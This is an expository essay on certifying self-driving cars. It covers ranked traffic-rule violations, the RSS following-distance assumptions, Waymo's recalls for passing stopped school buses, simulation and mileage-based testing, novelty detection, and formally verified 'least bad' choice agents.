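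One of their examples is a broken-down vehicle, with collisions ranked first, progress second and lane keeping third. Here the packed score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. A plan that goes round the vehicle and returns to the lane has bands of 0, 1 and 1, so it scores 5. One that stays in the lane and makes little progress scores 20, and one that ends in a collision scores 48. The software needs only to look for the lowest score. (The bands would not free the car in the four-rule example above, because zero has a band of its own and any time over the line still counts as worse than none.)

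The main experiment used 12 ranked rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The rule-by-rule method failed to find a plan in 51.3% of them. In the others, the rule-by-rule method and the packed score produced plans of nearly equal quality, but the first took 4.9 seconds on average and the second took 0.38 seconds. At a simulated junction, the car moved over for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

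This is a clear improvement, but 0.38 seconds is still nearly eight times the 50-millisecond limit for a fast planner. The search can also miss the best plan. Five other search methods each found a plan with a lower violation score in between 7% and 26% of scenarios. The software assumed that other road users would keep a constant speed, which gives none of the protection of reachable sets. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested it in the real world.

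Their results also depend heavily on details that an authority might overlook. When they scored lane violations by duration alone, the car drove off the road to let the ambulance pass and never came back. The 12-rule ranking puts lane keeping sixth and keeping to the schedule last, which reverses their order in the three-rule example. With that ranking, a car behind a lorry that blocked its lane would apparently wait for ever.

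Halder and colleagues intend the method for when the ordinary planner and any attempt at repair have failed. Because the violation is deliberate, they recommend that a safety operator or an automatic verification system approve it before the car acts. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre. This is close to the German arrangement for Level 4.

### How much risk to accept

Even an agreed order of priority among the rules does not determine what the car does, because a planner can't be sure how others will react. Wongpiromsarn considers a car travelling at 15 m/s with a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows down, some of them may step into the road because they think it is giving way.

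| Plan | Chance of hitting someone | Speed at impact | Other rules affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13 m/s | Slight delay to traffic |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0% | – | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Move 1 metre out of the lane | 0% | – | Lane keeping |

Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. If the authority accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep going, because doing so breaks no other rule. If the authority accepts only a smaller chance, the car should brake hard, or move over if the authority also tolerates a metre's deviation from the lane. Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going, although it seems more cautious. It is the best option only under certain measures that give great weight to the severity of the worst outcomes.

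These probabilities are invented, and a real car would have to estimate them. Still, the example shows that an authority that sets only the ranking leaves the manufacturer to decide how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable. Moving out of the lane is also risky. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

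### Whether to approve violations in advance

Some people want regulators to specify and certify which violations are permitted before a car goes on the road. A 2020 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes a limited version of this view, saying that automated vehicles should obey the law unless an exception is necessary to prevent a collision. Cars will encounter blocked lanes and ambulances, and if nobody specifies which rules take priority, their behaviour will depend on their training data or on an engineer's choice that no assessor sees.

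Ranking the rules also makes it possible to explain a decision afterwards. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another plan would have carried less risk under one rule, the chosen plan must have some chance of doing better under a rule that is not lower in priority. An investigator can ask which rule that was, but the explanation also depends on how well the ranking is justified. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that engineers have to document a rulebook's priorities explicitly at the design stage, and that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires them to be able to trace a specification to its origins.

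Opponents fear this would license lawbreaking. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software let them roll slowly through some junctions where every driver has to stop. Maierhofer and colleagues' recordings suggest that many people drive like that, and police officers often tolerate it. But a manufacturer that programs cars to do it changes the rule for a whole fleet. In 2018 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. All three would keep traffic moving, but mostly to the detriment of pedestrians.

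Another worry is that code can fix values people disagree about, as one of Censi and colleagues' tests illustrates. Their simulated car was driving at 9.5 m/s when two slow oncoming vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one on the wrong side of the road. The car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. That ranking limits the operator's liability by accepting a harder crash. Many passengers would object, and Wongpiromsarn cites preference data showing that people disagree about the best way to drive.

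The objections to letting self-driving cars break traffic rules are much stronger in some cases than in others. Rolling through a stop sign puts other people at risk to save a few seconds. Crossing a line on an empty road to pass a broken-down vehicle harms nobody, and British law already allows it. Refusing to specify any exceptions is also a value judgement, since a car that waits forever can block an ambulance behind it. The easiest permissions to justify are narrow ones that follow exceptions the law already makes, with a person approving anything beyond them.

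Censi and colleagues, themselves engineers, write that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national and global regulations to set those priorities after an informed public debate, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. They put human safety at the top but consider the order of the other rule groups open to discussion. An approval authority can refuse a car whose ranking of the rules it dislikes, but only a legislature, or a body with powers granted by one, can make an illegal manoeuvre legal.

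In the United States, the states write the traffic rules and the federal government regulates vehicle design, so a priority ranking built into a car's software falls under both. A legislature would also need more than one ranking. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving software, argues that different situations need different priorities. At a busy junction, for example, hesitating can confuse other drivers. The paper offers its own rankings only as baselines, so somebody would still have to decide which ranking applies on which road, and the car would have to recognise when a different one applied.

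## Why a proof of rule-following does not cover unanticipated situations

A proof that a car obeys a traffic rule applies only when the proof's assumptions are true. If one of them is false, the car may still obey the rule, through good design or luck, but the proof does not show that it will.

A situation can also fall outside the rules. If no formula covers floods, a car can satisfy every formula while driving into one. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled 3,791 of its automated driving systems because the software might let a vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water. A letter from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), describes the recall. Six weeks later Waymo reported another recall to NHTSA because vehicles might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Engineers can add a rule for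 each of these hazards once they know about it, but those rules won't cover the next unanticipated hazard.

### What a safe gap takes for granted

RSS, Mobileye's rule for following another car, gave a safe distance of about 83 metres when both cars travel at 30 m/s. That figure assumes a response within half a second, braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and at most 8 m/s² by the front car, and correct sensor readings. Changing one of these at a time gives the following distances:

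| What is different | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 m |
| The front car is doing 28 m/s, but the sensors report 30 | 90 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| The rear car takes a full second to respond | 111 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 125 m |
| The front car hits something and stops almost at once | 139 m |

Suppose the rear car stays exactly 83 metres behind a front car that brakes at 10 m/s², which is harder than the model's assumed maximum. In RSS's worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 34 km/h, even though the software has done everything its designers proved it would do. A false assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the minimum 4, it stops well before reaching the front car.

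The situation in the last row can arise with ordinary cars, as it does in motorway pile-ups. RSS assumes a limit on how hard the front car can brake, but a car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than any brakes could stop it.

The gap needed falls to about 31 metres if the whole road is wet and both cars can brake at only 3 m/s², because the front car also takes a long way to stop. The dangerous case is a road with uneven grip, where the front car brakes on dry tarmac and the car behind reaches a patch of ice or wet leaves. The software would need an estimate of the grip under its own tyres for the next hundred metres or so, but a car can't easily measure grip on a surface it hasn't reached.

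The theorem also covers only the road users on the software's list. In January 2026 a schoolgirl in Santa Monica, California, got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road in front of it. A Waymo taxi going 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At that speed, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 6 metres to stop, so braking can't reliably save a child who appears 3 metres ahead. The car has to slow down earlier, so its software must allow for people it can't see. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough, given how close it was to a school at drop-off time.

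### Checking or agreeing on the assumptions

Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast made the best-known version of this criticism in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Weast worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, the company that developed RSS. The three accept that RSS offers provable safety and examine how the proof applies on real roads. The condition of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the weather all affect braking, and they can change while the car is braking hard. If engineers assumed the worst value for each, the car would have to leave such large gaps that it would be of little use in traffic, and in some situations no guarantee would be possible.

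Koopman, Osyk and Weast also extended the RSS formula to cover collisions that happen partway through braking. The original formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s, responds in half a second and then brakes at 10 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². Comparing stopping distances gives a required gap of 20 metres. But with that gap, about three seconds after the front car starts braking, when both cars have slowed to 5 m/s, their calculated positions overlap by more than a metre, so they would already have collided.

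One reply is that the car can monitor its assumptions while driving. If the wheels slip more than expected, the software can lower its estimate of the available braking and increase its following distance. Koopman, Osyk and Weast similarly propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small sets of conditions, such as "dry and level" or "wet and downhill", each with its own braking values and proof. A car on a dry road then doesn't have to drive as if the road were icy. However, the car may still misidentify which set of conditions it is in.

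This would help, but only with assumptions that somebody wrote down and that the car can check in time. The car cannot tell how hard the car in front can brake until that car's driver brakes that hard. Engineers could assume that every car can brake at 12 m/s², but this would raise the gap from 83 to about 102 metres, and other drivers would probably keep moving into it.

Another reply is to standardise the assumptions. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering body IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but it doesn't set the values. Agreed values would let an authority compare two manufacturers' proofs, and would help a court decide whether a manufacturer had been reasonable. But a sports car could still brake harder than the agreed maximum, and the proofs would not cover that case.

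### Driving past stopped school buses

The best-documented failure of driverless cars to follow a traffic rule involves one of the clearest rules in American traffic law, which suggests that proofs do not fail mainly in strange situations. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, NHTSA told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

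On 22 September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta, with no safety operator on board, came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that was letting children off. The bus's lights were flashing, and its stop arm and front crossing arm were extended. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, before turning left and driving the full length of the bus on its left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

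In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras recorded Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing school buses. Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one, the taxi drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district told Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Atlanta's public schools reported six more violations to CBS.

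Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers a recall of 3,067 vehicles, filed on 10 December. It describes a conflict between two kinds of good behaviour, stopping for school buses and keeping out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the taxi drove on to get out of the way.

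The correction didn't require a garage visit, and Waymo installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall. Some of the five late violations in the Austin letter may therefore involve taxis that had not yet received it. That can't explain the incident on 1 December, when a taxi passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the chief of the school district's police, who spoke to FOX Business for *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025).

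The recall report links 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the district had counted by then. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the official explanation doesn't match the videos, because in many of them the taxi doesn't visibly stop or slow down. If that is right, the taxis had at least one other problem that correcting the conflict over priority vehicles would not have solved.

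### The wrong answer from Michigan

Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The street has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was light and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's own side of the road.

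The taxi sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane beside the taxi. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), doesn't explain why the worker answered incorrectly, and the investigation remains open.

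NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part remote workers played around school buses, in a letter sent on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked what criteria the workers or the software used to decide that a car could proceed.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district police official complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the taxis "were not learning". Koopman quotes the same official as saying about 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester.

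Koopman also points out that 24 violations by roughly 200 taxis is a much higher rate per vehicle than among Austin's human drivers, which he puts at around 1%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi that works all day meets far more school buses than a commuter's car does. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in its letter, but neither the recall report nor the NTSB account gives it.

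On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the correction was adequate. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the correction failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many incidents "most" refers to.

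NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if the later incidents all happened between November and March. Citations are an imperfect measure because a taxi gets one only if a camera or a police officer catches it, not every district has cameras on its buses, and schools close for the summer. Still, the Austin district alone was recording 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025. If Waymo's claim is accurate, something has improved a good deal, though it took several months and at least two attempts.

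### Right rule, wrong facts

A rule-checker would probably have helped with the fault described in the recall. The taxi had apparently recognised the bus and its signals, since it was already stopping for it, and then a competing priority made it move. A monitor with the school-bus formula and correct facts would have rejected the plan to drive on. (Waymo has not published how its software checks a plan against traffic law, so it may have had a check that failed.)

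On 12 January such a monitor might have done nothing. If the software records the signals as off because the worker answered "No", driving past the bus satisfies the formula, and the monitor reports that the car obeyed the law. The mistake happened before the monitor received its input, so verifying the formula, the monitor and the controller again would not reveal it.

Engineers could make this less likely by giving the monitor its own source of facts, for instance letting the taxi proceed only if the worker's answer and the cameras agree. A stricter version would let remote workers add reasons to stop but never remove any. The taxi would then stay stuck behind a bus whose stop arm had jammed, even though remote workers are there to solve such problems.

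None of this involved a new kind of situation, since every state legislature and Waymo had foreseen stopped school buses. An authority that worries only about unexpected situations could therefore miss a failure in an expected one. Such a failure can occur when an update to one part of the software changes how another part behaves, or when a person supplies a wrong fact.

### Searching for trouble before it finds the car

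Testing can find both kinds of failure, since it runs the whole system and doesn't depend on anyone's list of assumptions. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with this problem most directly. It covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, whereas ISO 26262 covers faults.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a known hazardous scenario, the developer can change the software or exclude the scenario from the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. The developer first has to find unknown hazardous scenarios, through road tests, simulation and analysis. Nobody can show that none are left, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

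The school-bus case doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. According to Waymo, the August release introduced the behaviour, making a known scenario hazardous, and its engineers didn't identify the cause until October. Developers therefore have to keep rerunning tests the car has already passed.

Simulation makes that practical, and it also allows a more aggressive search. *LawBreaker* (2022), by Yang Sun, Christopher Poskitt and colleagues, tests driving software against formal versions of Chinese traffic laws. The program runs a simulated drive, calculates how close the car came to breaking a law, and changes the drive to bring the car closer to a violation. For a school bus, such a search might start with lights that come on when the car is 60 metres away, then try 25 metres, then add a low sun or a lorry that hides the stop arm. Sun and colleagues ran the search on Apollo, the open-source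 driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They reported 14 violations of the laws and 173 test cases that caused accidents.

Formal rules are useful even for software that nobody can prove correct, because engineers can search for drives that violate the same formula a proof would have to establish. Any violation they find is a concrete drive that they can replay. Finding none is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed the situations in which the software breaks the rule.

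Most driving is uneventful, so most test miles, simulated or real, are wasted. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to act dangerously at the moments when it matters most, then corrected the results for how rarely real drivers do so. They report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The correction depends on a model of how people normally drive, so errors in that model can make the results wrong.

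All simulation is limited in a related way, because a search can only combine elements that are already in the simulator, though it may combine them in ways no engineer thought of. For example, a simulator whose remote workers never make mistakes would not have produced the events of 12 January.

### How far is far enough?

Miles on real roads don't have that limit, since reality supplies the situations. The difficulty is how many miles it takes. Suppose an automated driving system is involved in r deaths per mile on average. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then roughly:

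`P(no deaths) = e^(−r·n)`

At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death falls to 5% when r·n is about 3. After n miles without a death, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American human drivers, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did the same calculation with a slightly higher human death rate and got 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years at 25 mph around the clock.

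If one death occurs during the test, the distance needed rises to about 470 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of passing it by completing 300 million miles without a death.

At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for Waymo in October 2025, driving 300 million miles would take nearly three years. A large fleet could do that, but its software would change many times along the way. The release behind the school-bus recall was in broad use for about seven weeks, or some 14 million miles at that pace. Even with no deaths, 14 million miles would show only that the death rate is below about 21 per 100 million miles, a limit far above the rate for human drivers.

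A company can argue that its software releases are similar enough to add their miles together. This is often reasonable, but it can mislead, as the school-bus case shows. Waymo had completed 100 million miles by July 2025, all of them before the release that caused the problem. Koopman makes the same objection to using past mileage as evidence about current software.

The same arithmetic works for a single rule, with encounters in place of miles. To show that a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation. Simulation and staged tests can supply many of these encounters if the simulated buses look enough like real ones. According to The Texas Tribune, Waymo was collecting data on the Austin school district's buses in December 2025, apparently to improve how its vehicles recognise the buses' signals.

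### The chance of something new

Mileage puts a limit on how often bad things happen, but it is little help in estimating how many kinds of situation the fleet has yet to meet. I. J. Good published a simple estimate for that in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't seen.

Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 awkward situations and sorted them into types, and 300 of the records are each the only one of their type. The chance that the next awkward situation will be of a new type is then about 3%, because 3% of the records would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999.

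If the fleet meets 100 awkward situations a day, about three are of a new type. This number falls as records accumulate, but slowly if there are very many rare types, as there seem to be in traffic.

The estimate has three weaknesses that matter for certification. It depends on how finely the records are sorted. If "obstacle in the road" is one type, almost nothing will be new, but if a mattress and a sofa count separately, new types will never stop appearing. It also assumes that the next situation comes from the same mixture of roads and weather as the earlier ones, so an estimate from Phoenix doesn't apply to a city with snow. Finally, it doesn't distinguish dangerous novelties from harmless ones, such as a person in an unusual costume on the pavement, whom the car only has to drive past.

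Even so, an authority could reasonably ask for this number. A company that reports 3% of its records as one of a kind has a much weaker claim to have seen everything than one that reports 0.01%, as long as both sort their records the same way.

### Why a good crash record doesn't settle it

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers, but not yet their death rates. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks in a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. In December 2025 Waymo was claiming 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian-injury crashes, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall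 software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR also reported that independent analyses by two news outlets supported the general claim.

Waymo employees wrote the study, and the comparison depends on corrections for the many minor crashes that human drivers never report. Still, only a very large error would turn an 85% reduction into an increase. The results cover Waymo's vehicles in the cities where they drove, and they don't transfer to another company's software.

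In a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn and dusk and about twice as likely when turning. The data did not include how far each group drove in those conditions, so the exact multiples are doubtful. Still, one would expect software that learned mostly from common situations to do well on average and badly in some conditions.

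An average can hide such a patch, as some invented numbers show. Say human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.6, or 80% fewer. A certain situation comes up ten times in a million miles. Human drivers crash in one out of every 1,000 of these situations and the driverless cars in one out of 50, so the driverless cars are 20 times worse at it. Those crashes make up only 0.2 of the fleet's 0.6, so the fleet still has 80% fewer injury crashes overall.

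According to Waymo's recall report, none of the school-bus violations it covers led to a collision, so they don't appear in a comparison of crash rates. A fleet could illegally pass every stopped school bus it encountered and keep an excellent crash record until one of its cars hit a child.

Waymo answered questions about the buses with its overall safety figures, and a serious argument supports that answer. If the taxis stop running at school times, some of their passengers will travel in cars with human drivers, who have more crashes and also drive past school buses. According to the police official, the Austin district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, and Waymo claimed that it performed better than human drivers.

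Koopman replies that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every specific situation. Taken literally, this standard would keep a fleet off the road for one rare weakness, even if the fleet saved hundreds of lives elsewhere. For stopped school buses, though, his conclusion seems right, because Waymo could have avoided the buses while keeping most of its service and most of the benefit.

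Koopman suggests that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain (ODD) until it had solved the problem, by avoiding bus routes when school buses were running. Bus stops and their timetables are usually public. A taxi would still occasionally meet a bus unexpectedly. Koopman would then have it shut down safely, which requires a safe place to stop and a way to get there without passing the bus.

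## What the vehicle does when no rule or plan fits

A taxi that unexpectedly meets a school bus it was supposed to avoid has to recognise the problem, choose a response, carry it out and perhaps ask for help. The same steps apply to any situation the designers did not provide for. Fisher and colleagues assigned such decisions to the principles layer, the top of their three layers, but proposed only a few candidate requirements for it. An authority can still check parts of each step.

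### Noticing that something is wrong

The simpler kind of alarm is a monitor that compares current conditions with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). If the manufacturer excludes visibility below 100 metres, the monitor has to estimate visibility and compare it with a threshold. Engineers can prove that the software begins to stop the vehicle when the estimate falls below the threshold, and they can test the estimate in real fog. An authority could certify both through its usual process.

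Some limits are much harder to monitor. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A car can easily obey a ban on freeways because its map shows which roads are freeways. A ban on construction zones alone would have restricted Waymo less, but the cars would have had to recognise the zones from cones and temporary signs, which they apparently had trouble doing.

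The other kind of alarm detects unfamiliar input, meaning anything unlike the data that the car's neural networks learned from. The simplest version raises an alarm when the network's confidence in its best guess about an object is low. Others measure how far an image lies from the training images, or train the network on pictures with odd objects pasted in. All of them produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

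*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark by Robin Chan and colleagues, measures this trade-off on photographs of roads with unexpected objects, such as animals. The researchers set each detector to find 95% of the pixels in these objects. At that setting, a detector that used only the network's confidence wrongly flagged about 72% of the ordinary pixels, while the best method in the original comparison wrongly flagged 15%. Later methods wrongly flag only a few per cent on the same photographs.

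That is a big improvement, but unfamiliar situations are so rare that even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. In 10,000 scenes it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless as a taxi. An authority could certify the detector's rates, preferably measured on scenes the manufacturer has never seen, but they would apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar situations in the test.

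Neither the low-confidence alarm nor the operational design domain (ODD) monitor responds when the network confidently misreads a scene. Suppose the network classifies the white side of an overturned lorry as bright sky. A typical network divides 100% among the categories it knows, with no share for "none of these", so it can easily assign 99% to "sky". The ODD monitor doesn't trigger either, because the weather is fine and the road is on the map. A laser scanner that detects a solid object in the same place might catch the error, if the software compares the two. When a remote worker in Michigan wrongly told a taxi in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, the answer likewise had the same form as a correct one.

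### Choosing the least bad option

Once the software detects that its usual plans don't fit, it needs a way to choose among alternatives that may all be bad. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a software agent that makes this choice and a method for proving that it picks the least bad option. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, works through three examples with an unmanned aircraft.

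In normal flight, the agent uses plans that engineers have verified against the Rules of the Air, aviation's highway code. If no plan applies, or the one it tried isn't working, the agent gets new options from a separate planner. The planner labels each option with the principles that option might violate, and each principle has a rank. To compare two options, the agent sets aside the principles that both violate and looks at the worst remaining violation on each side. It prefers the option whose worst violation is less serious. If the two are equally serious, it prefers the option with fewer violations.

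In the first example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right.

| Option | Principles at risk, with rank (4 is worst) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
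| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left and runs over the runway lights. In the second example, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. It lands on an empty public road rather than in a field with people or one with power lines.

In the third example, another aircraft approaches head on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then turns left, which breaks only the right-turn rule. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent heads back to base. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, but the remaining option, an emergency landing, carries the same risk and also endangers objects on the ground.

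Dennis and colleagues checked this example with AJPF, the model checker that Alves and colleagues later used for their junction agent. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property. One property was:

`G( chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft → every other untried plan does too )`

Similar properties covered the lesser principles. Together they showed that the agent violates a principle only if every other untried plan violates one at least as serious.

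Dennis's later slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe a broader check in which the model checker tried every combination of violated principles for unnamed plans. This is more useful to an authority because it doesn't depend on which options come up. An authority could reasonably certify this step on such evidence, since the choice is a small, explicit calculation.

The proof takes the ranking as given, and a detail in the earlier paper shows how much depends on it. The program listing for the brake failure has the ranks the wrong way round, with damage to the agent's own aircraft at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. By the paper's own rule, an agent with those ranks would carry straight on into the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the least bad option. (This is presumably a slip in the printed listing, since the agent did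 turn left.)

People also disagree about the right order. Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) defined eight concerns for cars that can no longer avoid a collision and ordered them according to six ethical theories. The order changed with the theory.

The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. In the aircraft examples, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. If a real planner had overlooked a second worker standing to the left of the runway, the aircraft would have turned left and hit that worker without violating any proved property. The 2016 article therefore claims only that the agent picks the best plan "to the best of its beliefs". A "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each option, could supply the labels. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot with one. But predictions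 are probably least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is when the agent needs them.

A label is also all or nothing, so a 1% chance of hitting somebody counts the same as a certainty. The designers have to list every context in advance, such as each phase of flight, and what would violate each principle in it, so the circumstances are unforeseen only in the sense that no existing plan works.

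A system can make bad decisions even when its values seem sensible. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that taking the values from the people affected does not guarantee a correct system. Dennis's slides include a smart home that would not evacuate its residents in a fire. It scored their safety at +10 and their leaving the house at −1, but its decision rule forbade it to intend any negative consequence, and evacuating them presumably counts as intending them to leave. Dennis therefore recommends also testing specific scenarios in which people already know the right answer. An authority could keep a list of these scenarios and test every new release on them.

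### When stopping does harm

For a car, the least bad option is usually a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop. The United Nations' 2026 texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". SAE International's definition does not specify where the car stops. Stopping in the lane is quick, but another vehicle may hit the car. Pulling over removes that danger but requires more driving when the car, or its perception of the road, may be faulty. A fail-safe path can guarantee that the car stops without hitting anyone who obeys the law, but not that it stops in a good place.

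On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph and seriously injuring her.

Cruise said in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the taxi was supposed to pull out of traffic. Engineers investigating for Cruise found that a camera had the woman's legs in view but the software did not track her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so they would stay put after such a collision. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

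This was a confident misreading. If another car had really bumped the taxi from the side, pulling over would have been sensible, and an agent that ranked its options would have chosen it too, because nothing would have labelled the manoeuvre as dangerous to a person. A safer rule would depend less on working out what kind of collision had happened:

`G( halted_after_contact → ( halted W nobody_underneath ) )`

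W is the weaker "until" from the school-bus rule. After the car touches something and stops, it stays where it is until a person or sensor confirms that nobody is underneath. Engineers could prove that the software follows this rule. A car with a scratched bumper may block a lane for a while, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

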